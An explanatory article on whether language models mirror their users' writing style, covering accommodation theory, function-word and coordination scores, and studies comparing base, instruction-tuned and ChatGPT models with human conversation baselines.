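# Do larger and more heavily trained language models mirror their users' style more or less?

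## What style mirroring is and how it is measured

Style mirroring happens when one party in a conversation shifts their way of speaking or writing towards the other's. People do it with each other, and large language models, the text-generating systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, do it with their users. Suppose a user types "hey my bread keeps coming out flat, any idea why lol". A reply that mirrors this style might be "haha prob the yeast, is it old? try a new packet". A reply in a different style might be "Flat loaves are most often the result of expired yeast. Check the date on the packet, and if it has passed, replace the yeast with a fresh supply before you bake bread again." Both replies give the same advice, but the first matches the question's length, spelling, register (the variety of language that suits a situation, such as casual, formal or technical) and joking tone (the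 attitude or emotion that a text conveys). The second is longer and more formal.

Researchers usually call style mirroring "convergence". The main measures of it come from research on how people talk to each other.

### Accommodation and function words

Howard Giles and other social psychologists began studying style mirroring in the 1970s under the name speech accommodation theory, later communication accommodation theory. Accommodation covers any adjustment of one's language towards the other party's (convergence) or away from it (divergence). One of the theory's principles is that people converge when they want to reduce the social distance between them and diverge when they want to increase it (Giles and Gardikiotis, 2025, *Communication Accommodation Theory*). Convergence improves rapport if it is well judged and harms it if not. *Communication, context, and consequence* (Giles, Coupland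 and Coupland) gives an example of divergence in register, in which a young speaker proposes to "get it together at my place around 3:30" and a disdainful elder agrees to meet "at 15:30, at your house". A speaker can also keep to one style whoever is listening, which the literature calls maintenance.

Some of their finer distinctions matter for machines. Convergence can be partial or complete. Someone who speaks at 50 words a minute may speed up to 75, or to 100, with a partner who speaks at 100. It can also be one-sided. In one study of conversations between Americans and Japanese, the Americans made more small listening noises ("mmhm", "uh-huh") than they did among themselves, while their Japanese partners kept to their own high rate. A speaker can overshoot the partner's level. A speaker may also converge on one feature while diverging on another. In one experiment, women moved towards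 their male partners in the number of words they spoke and away from them in laughter.

The theory explains these behaviors by people's motives, such as reducing social distance, but a language model has no social distance to reduce. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, compared sixteen models of different sizes and training. They warn that a model can behave like a person on these measures without the same cause. It is therefore safer to apply the theory's terms to models than its explanations.

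To separate style from topic, most studies count function words, such as pronouns, articles, prepositions and conjunctions. Two people discussing bread will both write "yeast" whatever their style, but the topic doesn't dictate how often they write "the" or "not", and hardly anyone notices how often they do. *Linguistic style matching in social interaction* (Niederhoffer and Pennebaker, 2002) applied text analysis to natural conversations and found that pairs of speakers matched each other's word use both over the whole conversation and from turn to turn. *Chameleons in imagined conversations* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee, 2011) describes an earlier experiment in which shopkeepers who were asked by telephone "At what time does your shop close?" were more likely to say "At five o'clock" than "five o'clock".

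The usual word lists come from the program Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC). Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee used nine of its classes, totaling 451 words: personal pronouns, impersonal pronouns, articles, auxiliary verbs, conjunctions, prepositions, negations, frequent adverbs, and quantifiers such as "some" and "many". Blevins and colleagues use the same nine. An average over all the classes can hide changes in opposite directions. In the Watergate transcripts, for example, as Richard Nixon's relationship with John Dean deteriorated, Nixon converged more on Dean's use of articles but diverged on other features. Function words also don't capture much of what a reader would call style, such as the "lol", the missing capitals and the friendliness in the bread example.

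### Stages of training, and size

A chat assistant is trained in several stages, and researchers can test the model from each stage separately if the developer releases it.

The first stage produces a base model, also called a pretrained model, which is trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text. A base model isn't trained specifically to answer a user. Given the question about flat bread, it produces whatever would plausibly come next in a document containing those words, which could be a reply in the same slangy thread or a second complaint from the same baker. To get a conversation from it, an experimenter has to lay out a dialogue and let the model continue it. Blevins and colleagues did this with the instruction "Continue this conversation based on the given context", followed by the earlier turns.

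The next stage is instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of requests paired with good answers. The model learns to treat its input as something to respond to. It also learns the style of the example answers, which may be unrelated to the style of the requests.

The next stage is preference training, in which people, or a second model that imitates their judgments, compare alternative answers to the same request. Training then pushes the language model towards the kind of answer they rate higher. This could strengthen mirroring if raters prefer answers that sound like the person asking, or weaken it if they prefer a particular polished style for everyone.

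A chat model is one that has been through instruction tuning and usually preference training as well. Models that developers label "instruction-tuned" have often had preference training too, so comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version may measure the combined effect of both stages.

The public uses a deployed chat product, which combines a chat model with standing instructions that the user never sees, filters, and sometimes a memory of earlier conversations. The company can also replace the model without changing the product's name. Logs of such a product show how it behaves with real users, but not which component caused the behaviour. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) uses ChatGPT logs and does not try to separate the influence of the later training from that of the base model, because it has no basis for comparison.

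A model's size, as distinct from its training stage, is its number of parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. Blevins and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 3 models at 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3 models at 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, for sixteen models in all. Developers of open models publish their parameter counts, but companies that sell chat products mostly do not, so researchers can seldom use findings about ChatGPT to compare models by size.

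### Two scores

Psychologists designed the style-matching score for pairs of people in conversation. Let *a* be the rate of some feature in one turn and *b* its rate in the other. The score is

1 − |*a* − *b*| / (*a* + *b*)

and it runs from 0 to 1. If personal pronouns make up 10% of the words in a user's message and 6% of the words in the reply, the score is 1 − 4/16 = 0.75. A reply at 14% would score 1 − 4/24, or about 0.83, so an excess costs less than a shortfall of the same number of points. With function words, researchers usually compute the score for each of the nine classes and take the average.

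Blevins and colleagues apply the same formula to the length of a turn. The question about bread has 11 words. The casual reply also has 11 and scores a perfect 1, while the leaflet has 33 and scores 1 − 22/44 = 0.5. They also measure the overlap in proper nouns between the reply and the turn before it, and the share of words in the reply that are new.

The style-matching score is unstable when it is calculated on single turns. The bread question contains no article, so any reply that contains one scores 0 on that class, as both invented replies do. If neither turn contained an article, the fraction would be 0/0. The original formula avoids this by adding a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes the score 1. A model can therefore score higher when a word class it rarely uses appears in neither turn.

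The formula is symmetric, so swapping *a* and *b* doesn't change the score. A score of 0.75 therefore doesn't show which party changed their style, or whether either did. Two people who both write short, plain sentences will score high from their first exchange. *Three explanations for the link between language style matching and liking*, a dissertation, challenges the assumption in earlier research that similarity between speakers arises from convergence during the conversation, since some of it may have existed before they met.

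Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee use a directional measure, the coordination score. It concerns only whether a turn contains a feature at all, and it compares two probabilities:

P(reply has the feature | previous turn has it) − P(reply has the feature)

For example, mirroring of negation ("no", "not", "never") could be scored over 50 exchanges, each consisting of a user message and a model reply. The model uses a negation in 15 of its 50 replies, so its usual rate is 0.30. Twenty of the user's messages contain a negation, and 9 of the model's replies to those messages also contain one, a rate of 0.45. The score is the difference between the two rates, 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15. If only 4 of those 20 replies had contained a negation and the usual rate were unchanged, the score would have been 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10. A negative score indicates divergence.

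The same calculation, applied to exchanges that the model opens and the user answers, measures how far the user coordinates with the model. If users put a negation in 25% of the messages that follow a negation from the model, and in 24% of their messages overall, their score is 0.01. In this invented example, the model follows the user but the user hardly follows the model. A symmetric score would combine both directions into one number and hide that difference.

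Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee give another reason for the one-way design. They argue that if a user writes only "What?", which contains no article, a reply with an article should not count as a failure to adapt, at least not in the same way as a reply that omits a feature the user did use. The correlation coefficient, which Niederhoffer and Pennebaker had used, treats the two cases alike.

The "usual rate" in the coordination score includes the replies being tested. The score therefore equals the difference between how often the feature appears in replies to messages that contain it and in replies to messages that don't, multiplied by the share of messages that lack it. In the worked example, 6 of the 30 replies to messages without a negation contained one, a rate of 0.20. The difference is 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25, and 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, which matches the earlier score. A feature that appears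 in nearly every message cannot score high, however closely the model follows it. Length also affects the score, because long messages tend to draw long replies, which are more likely to contain any given feature. Typical scores are small. In conversations between people, Blevins obtained averages over the nine classes of between 0.020 and 0.036.

The two scores can differ widely for the same model. A model that writes the same way to everyone will have a coordination score near zero, because its replies do not depend on what came before, but it will score high on style matching with any user who happens to write as it does. Studies of how training affects mirroring therefore need to distinguish between a model becoming less responsive and its habits just moving further from its users'.

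### What a score has to beat

A style-matching score of 0.75 means little on its own, because any two stretches of English share many function words. The simplest remedy is to compare it with a random baseline. Blevins and colleagues replaced each reply with an utterance from a random point in a random conversation in the same collection and computed the score again. The difference between the real reply's score and this baseline measures the matching beyond what the genre alone would produce.

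Beating the random baseline shows that a model mirrors at all. Testing whether it mirrors more than a person would requires a human baseline, which can be obtained in two ways. Blevins and colleagues took existing dialogues between two speakers, had the model take over one part from the sixth turn on, and also scored the original speaker's line at the same point. The model and the human respond to the same preceding line, so their replies can be compared directly, but the other speaker's lines are fixed in advance and never react to what the model writes. Blevins used the second approach, comparing ChatGPT logs with two separate sets of human dialogues, one of everyday conversations and one of technical support chats. The logs contain real users who react to the model, but their topics and turn lengths don't match those of the human dialogues.

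In this literature, a model "over-converges" when it scores above the human baseline. This differs from overshooting in accommodation theory, where a speaker goes past the partner's own level. A model may over-converge without using any stylistic feature more often than the user does.

The human baseline is less demanding than one might expect. Blevins and colleagues first checked whether the human lines were closer to the previous turn than random lines were. On proper nouns and the share of new words, the human lines were closer in all three collections, but on length they were closer only in the everyday dialogues. On function words, they were significantly closer in eight of the nine classes for radio interviews, five for everyday dialogues, and one, auxiliary verbs, for film scripts.

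The film scripts come from a collection built by Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee, who found significant coordination there in all nine classes. They used the directional score on 220,579 exchanges, while Blevins and colleagues used the symmetric score on 1,000 conversations. The smaller sample or the change of score could explain why the two studies reached such different results. Scripted dialogue does seem to contain less mirroring than real talk (the 2011 study found more among Twitter users, in every class), but that cannot explain a difference between two studies of the same scripts. A finding that people "do not mirror" in some setting may therefore depend heavily on how mirroring is measured.

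A third method compares a conversation with other conversations. If a user's language is closer to their partner's than to that of speakers in unrelated conversations, the similarity is specific to that pair, and genre alone does not explain it. It may still come from the topic, since two people discussing the same subject tend to build similar sentences. To control for topic, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee measured coordination between a turn and the next one, then between a turn and the reply three places later in the same conversation, where the subject is probably still the same. The score fell for every class, in some cases sharply. It also fell when they shuffled the order of each speaker's lines. These results show that something about the immediately preceding turn triggers part of the effect.

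A reply in a conversation can also match the speaker's own earlier style. Film characters coordinated with their own earlier lines much more than with anyone else's. Blevins and colleagues compared the first line a model produced with each of the five turns before it. On most measures, the line resembled the earlier turns of the role the model had taken over more than the other speaker's turns, as human replies do. A model in that position is matching two speakers' styles at once, and only one of those speakers is the user.

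### A steady level and a rising one

"The model adapts to its user" can mean that the model mirrors to the same degree in every reply, or that it mirrors more as it sees more of the user's writing. In the first case, its coordination score might be 0.07 at both the second and tenth turns. In the second, the score might rise from 0.02 to 0.12 over the same turns. The average over the conversation could be 0.07 in both cases.

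Blevins tested whether coordination grows over the course of a conversation in WildChat, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users agreed to share, from the time of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. She fitted 32 straight lines of coordination score against turn position, with separate lines for users and the model, for each of eight languages, and for function words and common nouns. Ten had a slope significantly different from zero at the 5% level, and five of those were also significant at the 1% level. Chance alone would produce one or two at 5%, so some of these trends are probably real, but they have no common direction. In Russian, both users and ChatGPT coordinated more on function words as the conversation went on, while in Portuguese both coordinated less. People talking to people showed no significant trend on function words. Mirroring in these conversations seems to be present from early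 on and to stay steady.

Blevins points out that two speakers' language can grow more similar over a conversation even if the amount each reply mirrors the previous message stays constant. She raises this because a study by Chen and colleagues of 1,319 English conversations with GPT-4o had reported that users converged progressively on personal pronouns, though not on any other feature it examined. That study measured whether speakers grew more similar to their own partner than to random conversations, while Blevins measured how speakers responded to the previous turn, so both results can be right.

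## The view that mirroring weakens with instruction tuning and size

Most of the evidence for this view comes from one experiment, which Blevins and colleagues presented in March 2026 at EACL, a European conference on computational linguistics. They found that the models they tested almost always mirrored the conversations they joined, and that base models often did so more than people do. They report that instruction-tuned and larger models mirrored less. They interpret this to mean that base models mimic too much and that tuning often brings them closer to what a person would do. The evidence about tuning is much better than the evidence about size.

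### Putting a model into someone else's conversation

The experiment reused existing dialogues from three English collections. DailyDialog contains conversations about daily life written by learners of English, the second collection contains film scripts, and the third contains transcripts of interviews on NPR, the American public radio network. Blevins and colleagues kept conversations with two speakers and at least six turns, up to 1,000 per collection. This left 707 conversations from DailyDialog and 1,000 from each of the others.

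The model wrote one speaker's lines from the sixth turn on, while the partner's lines stayed unchanged, even where they no longer fitted. From the eighth turn on, the model's context also included its own earlier replies. Each of the sixteen models wrote 1,918 replies for DailyDialog, 2,280 for the film scripts and 6,568 for NPR.

In one example, a hotel guest orders breakfast for the next morning and a member of staff asks when to bring it. The original guest said "About seven thirty", while the base Llama model with 3 billion parameters answered "At 7:30 AM." The prompt labeled the staff's lines as the user's and the guest's lines as the assistant's. A tuned model therefore had to play a customer in the role where it had been trained to help, whereas a base model had no such training. This mismatch could explain some of the difference between the two kinds of model.

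The researchers cut off every reply at 40 tokens, or roughly 30 words. That leaves room for a typical turn in the film scripts (11 words) or DailyDialog (13), but not for a typical NPR turn (48). After a small search on some of the film conversations, they also chose sampling settings that make a model favor its most likely words.

They then scored each reply against the partner's turn just before it, on length, function words, proper nouns and new words. For example, a customer in a flower shop says "I will take ten roses" (5 words). The original florist asks "Do you want to add some baby's breath for that?" (10 words), and a base model asks "Do you want them delivered?" (5 words). The random line, taken from another conversation, is a 12-word remark about bright rooms and a quiet house. For length, the style-matching formula gives the random line 1 − 7/17 = 0.59, the florist 1 − 5/15 =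 0.67 and the model 1.

The model has over-converged on length by the study's definition, though its question may be short for reasons unrelated to the customer's short order. None of the three replies repeats any of the customer's words, so they score the same on new words and proper nouns. A single exchange is very weak evidence, and the findings are all based on averages over at least a couple of thousand replies.

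Blevins and colleagues treat shared proper nouns as a rough sign that two turns have a topic in common, so this measure is closer to content than to style. Their printed formula for new words gives the share of repeated words instead. It divides the number of distinct words that the reply shares with the previous turn by the number of distinct words in the reply. If the florist had said "Ten roses it is then", two of the five words would be the customer's, and the printed formula would give 0.4. The scores in the paper must be the share of new words, which here is 0.6. On DailyDialog, the original human replies average 0.757 and random lines average 0.789. If those were shares of repeated words, random lines would repeat more of the previous turn than real answers do. Blevins and colleagues also read a lower score as more mirroring, which only makes sense if the score measures new words.

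### How often models beat chance, and people

Blevins and colleagues tested 16 models on three collections, giving 48 combinations for each measure. For each combination, they tested whether the model's replies were significantly closer to the previous turn than random lines were. The replies were closer in 81% of the combinations on length, 85% on new words, and 100% on proper nouns. On function words, averaged over the nine classes, the models scored above the random lines in 44 of the 48 combinations.

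The perfect record on proper nouns is limited evidence of mirroring, because a model can beat the random baseline by occasionally repeating a name. A line from an unrelated conversation hardly ever mentions the same people or places, so the baseline is 0.0005 for DailyDialog and zero for the film scripts. Random lines score much closer to real replies on function words and length, so beating them on those measures is stronger evidence.

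In the more demanding comparison with people, models significantly outscored the original speaker in 62.5% of the combinations on length, 35.4% on proper nouns and 79.2% on new words. On function words, the figure ranged from 10.4% to 56.25%, depending on the word class. The length result is the least reliable of these, because the paper's length scores for NPR and the film scripts are identical.

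These percentages pool base and tuned models, but the published scores allow the two to be separated. The 79.2% for new words is 38 of the 48 combinations, including all 24 with a base model and 14 of the 24 with a tuned one. So every base model, whatever its size, reused its partner's words more than the original speakers did in all three collections. For proper nouns, tuned models accounted for most of the cases where models outscored people, at least 16 of 17.

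### Base and tuned versions of the same model

The table gives DailyDialog scores for the largest Gemma model and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A higher score means more mirroring, except for new words, where a lower score means more.

| Source of the reply | Length | Function words | Proper nouns | New words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original human speaker | 0.691 | 0.538 | 0.015 | 0.757 |
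| Random line | 0.663 | 0.505 | 0.001 | 0.789 |
| Gemma 27B, base | 0.675 | 0.566 | 0.020 | 0.687 |
| Gemma 27B, instruction-tuned | 0.610 | 0.493 | 0.067 | 0.761 |
| Llama 8B, base | 0.691 | 0.576 | 0.020 | 0.678 |
| Llama 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.718 | 0.553 | 0.037 | 0.728 |

Gemma 27B fits the view well. With tuning, its function-word score falls from 0.566 to 0.493. This drop of 0.073 is more than twice the 0.033 difference between a real reply and a random line. The share of new words rises by about as much as the function-word score falls, and the length score drops too.

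Llama 8B changes less. Its function-word score falls by 0.024 and its share of new words rises by 0.050, but its length score goes up, so the tuned version mirrors length more than the base version does. The function-word score falls and the share of new words rises in both models, as they do in the other six pairs on DailyDialog.

The paper also reports that tuned models are often closer to human behavior. In the table, this is true of new words for both models and of function words for Llama. But tuning takes Gemma's function-word score past the human level, from 0.028 above it to 0.045 below it, which is also below the random line. Gemma's length score moves further from the human one too. Its low function-word score may reflect strong habits of its own rather than a weaker response to its partner.

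Proper nouns are the exception, as the authors point out. Tuned Gemma's proper-noun score is more than three times its base version's and more than four times the human score. Tuned Llama's is nearly twice its base version's. On DailyDialog and the film scripts, the base models' scores stay much closer to those of the original speakers, while the tuned models keep repeating names from the previous turn.

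The claim about size is weaker than the claim about instruction tuning. The abstract says that larger models converge less than smaller ones, but the body of the paper describes the trend as slight and not statistically significant. The slides for the accompanying talk conclude that training affects mirroring more than size does.

### The same replies, scored on grammar

The experiment measured words and length, but style also includes sentence structure. Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, measured grammatical overlap in the DailyDialog replies that Blevins and colleagues had released. The method breaks each turn into grammatical rules, such as "a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase", and checks whether each rule in the partner's turn reappears in the reply.

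At first, the result seems to contradict the view that instruction tuning weakens mirroring. In all eight pairs, the tuned model reused more of its partner's grammar than the base model did, and across all pairs the odds that a given grammatical rule would reappear were 56% higher after tuning. Every tuned model also reused more of the partner's grammar than the original human speaker had.

However, tuned replies also shared more grammar with turns from unrelated conversations, which the models had never seen. Eberstadt therefore measured how much the real previous turn added. Replacing an unrelated turn with the real one multiplied the odds of a grammatical match by about 3.2 for base models and 2.4 for tuned models. So tuned models share more grammar with any turn, related or not, and depend less on what their partner has just said.

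Much of the higher level comes from how much grammar a reply contains. A reply that uses thirty different rules will match more of any sentence than one that uses ten. When Eberstadt held the number of distinct rules constant, the odds that a tuned model would reuse a given rule were about 40% lower than for a base model. A model determines the size of its own reply as it writes, so Eberstadt treats this comparison as a description, not as proof of what tuning causes. It still favors the view that tuning weakens mirroring, at least if mirroring means responsiveness. But in the finished reply, which is what a user sees, the tuned model's sentences have more in common with the user's own. Eberstadt found no steady trend with model size, and the tuned model that exceeded people by the most was the smallest Llama.

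### Matching both speakers

A model's first line, like the original human reply, tends to resemble the earlier turns of the speaker it replaces more than the partner's. The similarity scores therefore zigzag from turn to turn, higher for the replaced speaker's turns and lower for the partner's. Blevins and colleagues take this as a sign that models respond to who is speaking and don't just blend all the earlier turns.

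On DailyDialog, the difference between base and tuned models appears at each of the five earlier turns, including those of the speaker the model replaces. If tuning had specifically reduced adaptation to the partner, the difference should appear mainly on the partner's turns. Tuning therefore seems to weaken the model's fit to the conversation as a whole.

Proper nouns again show a different pattern. The models' overlap with earlier turns follows the human pattern less closely, then jumps at the turn just before the reply. Blevins and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards recent material. They also found small rises in overlap with the first turn of the conversation on several measures.

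In a chat product, the model has no earlier speaker to imitate, because the assistant's previous turns are its own and no conversation precedes the user's first message. The paper leaves open whether models would keep the two roles apart in that setting. It also lists as limits that the conversations are fixed and in English, that few resemble a user asking an assistant for information, and that no model tested has more than 70 billion parameters. Blevins's later paper on ChatGPT logs calls the experiment a synthetic evaluation.

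### Why tuning might weaken mirroring

Everything up to this point is measurement. The explanation that Blevins and colleagues offer is a hypothesis, and they present it as one.

The argument for this view begins with pretraining, which uses complete documents, many of them written by one author in a consistent style. If the first half of a forum post is all in lower case with no full stops, the second half probably is too. A model that picks up on this will predict the post better, so training rewards it for continuing in whatever style it has been given. In a conversation, the same model continues in the style used there. This would produce mirroring without any social motive, and could easily produce more of it than people show.

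Single-author documents can't be the full explanation, because the models also distinguish between two speakers. Training text includes interviews, scripts and forum threads, in which each speaker's earlier lines help to predict that speaker's later ones. A model that learned from such text could produce the zigzag. This goes further than the authors' proposal, but it fits their general idea that models mirror because mirroring helps prediction.

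Other cases in which a model's output follows its input are cited in support of the idea. One is structural priming, in which a recent example of a sentence pattern makes that pattern more likely. After "I gave you the book", people are more likely to say "you sent your mother the letter" than "you sent the letter to your mother". Sinclair and colleagues tested language models for this effect in *Structural Persistence in Language Models* (2021). Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, found that rarer elements in the first sentence prime a model more strongly, as they do people. Eberstadt found the same tilt towards rarer grammar in the DailyDialog replies, and it was weaker in the tuned models. These studies make it more plausible that models tend to continue what they read, but they don't show that single-author documents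 are the reason.

Blevins and colleagues suggest that base models use fewer new words because their training fits them closely to their input, while instruction tuning encourages a model to introduce new information. This is reasonable, since the example answers used in tuning usually tell the user something that wasn't in the question. But the experiment compares finished models. The researchers didn't change the training documents, inspect the tuning examples or test the models partway through tuning, so they can show that scores differ after tuning but not which part of tuning was responsible.

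Some evidence also suggests that "new information" is the wrong description. Tuned models repeat more names than base models, the opposite of what that description predicts. Eberstadt measured how close each reply was in meaning to the previous turn, and the tuned model's replies were closer on average in all eight pairs.

A third result comes from a study of a different problem. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts that contained an irrelevant detail. When told that a man likes yellow and asked to complete a sentence about his job, GPT-4o made him a school bus driver. The researchers call this semantic leakage. They paired each of 109 such prompts with a version that left out the detail, and counted how often the completion was closer in meaning to the detail when the prompt included it. A model unaffected by the detail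 would score 50%. On one of their similarity measures, the base Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters scored 69.6% and its tuned version 78.1%. The tuned version leaked more in all five Llama pairs they tested.

Instruction tuning might tie a model more closely to what the user is talking about and less closely to how the user writes. That would explain the names, the closeness in meaning and the leakage, as well as the drop in function-word scores. If tuning simply made models less sensitive to their input, leakage should have gone down. This explanation is still a guess, and it draws on studies with different tasks. Completing a sentence about a man who likes yellow, for example, isn't much like holding a conversation.

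Some of the rise in new words could also come from longer replies alone, with no change in the model's tendency to reuse its partner's words. Suppose the user's message has 6 distinct words. A 5-word reply that repeats 2 of them is 60% new, while a 20-word reply that repeats 4 of them is 80% new. The second reply reuses twice as many of the user's words but scores as mirroring less. Eberstadt's results imply that tuned replies contained more grammatical material than base replies, so they were probably longer too. Eberstadt's comparison at equal size addresses this problem for grammar, but Blevins and colleagues report no similar control for words.

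## The view that chat models mirror users more than people do

In the experiment by Blevins and colleagues, the models wrote lines for characters and interview guests, but most people use a language model as an assistant that answers their own messages and has been through every stage of training. Three studies looked at OpenAI's models in that form. Two used logs of real conversations, and in both the model mirrored its users about twice as much as the users mirrored it. In the third, GPT-4o talked to itself and adapted its grammar to its partner's about as much as people do on the telephone. This is good evidence that models still mirror strongly after all their training. Whether they mirror more than people do depends on which people the researchers compare them with, and none of the three studies can show which stage of training causes the mirroring.

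### ChatGPT and its users

Blevins sampled conversations of two to ten exchanges from WildChat, which holds about a million conversations, taking up to 5,000 in each of eight languages. She computed the coordination score in both directions. For a human baseline, she used 5,000 conversations from DailyDialog and 5,000 from the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, in which people ask for and give help with the Ubuntu operating system. Both collections are old enough that a chatbot is unlikely to have written any of the text.

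She scored nouns as well as function words. For each collection she took the 100 most frequent nouns. Where a suitable dictionary existed, she kept only those with at least one synonym, so that using the noun involved some choice.

The table gives her English scores. The last column covers the helpers in the Ubuntu chats because their role is closest to ChatGPT's.

| Feature | ChatGPT | Its users | DailyDialog speakers | Ubuntu helpers |
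|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function words, average | 0.068 | 0.035 | 0.036 | 0.020 |
| Negations | 0.213 | 0.081 | −0.005 | 0.011 |
| Personal pronouns | 0.086 | 0.048 | 0.028 | 0.019 |
| Quantifiers | 0.067 | 0.033 | 0.084 | 0.040 |
| Adverbs | 0.063 | 0.032 | 0.039 | 0.016 |
| Impersonal pronouns | 0.051 | 0.031 | 0.048 | 0.021 |
| Articles | 0.041 | 0.028 | 0.046 | 0.025 |
| Conjunctions | 0.035 | 0.021 | 0.038 | 0.024 |
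| Auxiliary verbs | 0.033 | 0.022 | 0.015 | 0.013 |
| Prepositions | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.019 |
| Nouns | 0.442 | 0.141 | 0.132 | 0.103 |

ChatGPT mirrors its users more than they mirror it on every measure. The gap is smallest for prepositions, at 22%. Among function words, it is largest for negation, at 164%. For nouns, the model's score is more than three times the users'. The users mirror ChatGPT about as much as people mirror each other. Blevins concludes that people accommodate a modern language model as they would another person, while the model mirrors them far more than a person would.

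The second half of that conclusion is less secure for function words than the averages suggest. ChatGPT mirrors more than the Ubuntu helpers in all nine classes, but more than the DailyDialog speakers in only five. The DailyDialog speakers mirror more on quantifiers, articles, conjunctions and prepositions. Negation alone accounts for about three quarters of the difference between ChatGPT's average and theirs. Without negation, ChatGPT still mirrors function words about twice as much as people solving a software problem (an average of 0.050, against 0.022 for the Ubuntu helpers), but only a little more than people in everyday conversation (0.041 for the DailyDialog speakers).

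Blevins treats negation as an outlier. She suggests that users may mirror negation more than people do in the human dialogues because the model mirrors it so heavily, but she doesn't explain why the model does. The subjects users raise don't seem to explain it. It may be hard to respond to "the code doesn't run" or "don't mention the price" without another negation, but people with a broken Ubuntu installation must write "doesn't work" just as often, and nobody in those chats mirrors negation to a significant degree.

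The noun result is much larger, with ChatGPT far ahead of both human collections. But noun reuse reflects content more than style. Someone who asks about a customer will probably get an answer containing "customer", and the score doesn't show whether the model had any reason to choose between "customer" and "client". ChatGPT also nearly always answers the user's last message, while a user can change the subject or just say thanks. That difference alone could make the model look more responsive.

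The Ubuntu chats are a partial check on this, because they also have one person asking for help and another answering. The helpers scored 0.103 on nouns and the people they were helping scored 0.104. On function words the scores were 0.020 and 0.022. Answering questions doesn't seem to raise a person's score, but part of ChatGPT's lead may still come from the length of its replies.

### The same gap in eight languages

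In all eight languages, ChatGPT mirrored its users more than they mirrored it. Its average mirroring score for function words ranged from 0.048 (Portuguese) to 0.135 (Italian), while the users' average ranged from 0.016 (Chinese) to 0.052 (Italian). For nouns, ChatGPT's scores ranged from 0.360 (Turkish) to 0.590 (Chinese), and the users' from 0.107 to 0.144.

English has the smallest relative gap on both measures. The model's English function-word score is 95% above the users', compared with 213% in Chinese. If English is unusual in this way, English-only research may understate how one-sided the mirroring is.

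Mirroring levels don't compare well across languages. The Italian dictionary covers only five of the nine word classes, and one of them, quantifiers, has a score of 0.337, which raises the Italian average. In the Turkish data, the list of frequent "nouns" includes the English words "the", "and" and "for", probably because Turkish users mixed English into their messages and there was no Turkish synonym dictionary to filter them out. These faults affect both speakers, so comparing model and user within each language is safer. In the seven languages other than English, ChatGPT mirrors its users more than they mirror it, but the human dialogues are all in English, so how much two people would mirror each other in those languages is unknown.

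Coordination showed no common trend over these conversations. The steepest change Blevins found was in Chinese, where ChatGPT's noun score fell by 0.053 per turn. In English, the same score rose by 0.008 per turn.

### Partners compared with strangers

The second study, *Who Accommodates Whom?* (Chen, Guan and Jeong, 2026), addresses the same question with a later model, a different measure and different conversations from WildChat. The researchers analyzed 1,319 English conversations with GPT-4o, each with at least five exchanges, and measured the rate of ten kinds of function word in every turn. Their list divides personal pronouns into four groups and adds hedges such as "maybe" and connectives such as "however".

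They then compared turns by cosine similarity, which depends on the relative sizes of the ten rates, not their overall level. If a message has 4% articles and 8% prepositions and the reply has 5% and 10%, the ratio is the same, so the two would score 1 on those categories. Two turns with no category in common would score 0.

Each comparison has a random baseline. To measure the model's side, Chen and colleagues scored a GPT-4o reply against the user message before it, then against a message picked at random from some other user's conversation. To measure the user's side, they scored a user's message against the GPT-4o reply before it, then against a reply that GPT-4o had given to somebody else. They fitted a regression to each set of scores:

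similarity = β₀ + β₁ × own partner + β₂ × turn + β₃ × own partner × turn

"Own partner" is 1 when the two turns come from the same conversation and 0 when one comes from a stranger's conversation. The equation also has an adjustment for each conversation and an error term. β₀ is the similarity to a stranger at an average point in the conversation, and β₁ is the extra similarity to one's own partner. β₂ is the change in similarity to strangers from one turn to the next. β₃ is the change in the extra similarity from one turn to the next, so a positive value means that a speaker grows more similar to their own partner than the general drift would explain.

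The extra similarity, β₁, was 0.068 for GPT-4o and 0.037 for its users. This ratio of 1.8 is close to the 1.9 that Blevins found for English function words with older models and a different score. The two methods have different weaknesses but give the same direction and a similar size. Both effects are small, though, compared with the variation between turns, at a little under a fifth of a standard deviation for the model and about a tenth for the users.

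Chen and colleagues left GPT-4o's first reply out of these figures because a user's first message has no earlier reply to compare it with, and they wanted to compare the same turns on both sides. In that first reply, which they report separately, the extra similarity was 0.171, two and a half times the later average. It then stayed flat, with a β₃ of 0.0002 per turn. Including the first reply changes β₃ to −0.005 and makes it statistically significant, which would look like a gradual decline in mirroring, though the decline comes entirely from that one turn per conversation.

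Chen and colleagues interpret the pattern as strong adaptation to the opening message, followed by a steady level. They add that hidden instructions or memory settings, which the logs don't record, may have raised the first reply's score. Message length may also play a part. An opening message often sets out a whole task, while later ones can be as short as "make it funnier", which has hardly any function words for a reply to match. The median user message in the sample had only 18 tokens. The model could therefore be equally responsive throughout but have less to match after the first message.

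Users, by contrast, converged gradually on pronouns. Their extra similarity rose by 0.004 per turn, and only for "I" and "you" words. By this measure, the model reaches its usual level of mirroring almost at once, while users slowly move towards the model.

Topic confounds this design more than it confounds the comparison between the two directions. The strangers came from the whole collection, regardless of topic. Even if the model never adapts to anyone, a reply about a programming error will resemble the message it answers more than a message from someone writing a love poem. Chen and colleagues sorted the conversations by keyword and found that the users' extra similarity was 0.055 in coding conversations and 0.061 in creative writing, but only 0.018 in conversations that matched none of their keywords. They attribute the high coding figure to topic. They don't break down the model's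 extra similarity this way, but it too is concentrated in articles and prepositions, which they regard as tied to topic. Some of the 0.068 therefore probably comes from the shared task, but the study doesn't show how much.

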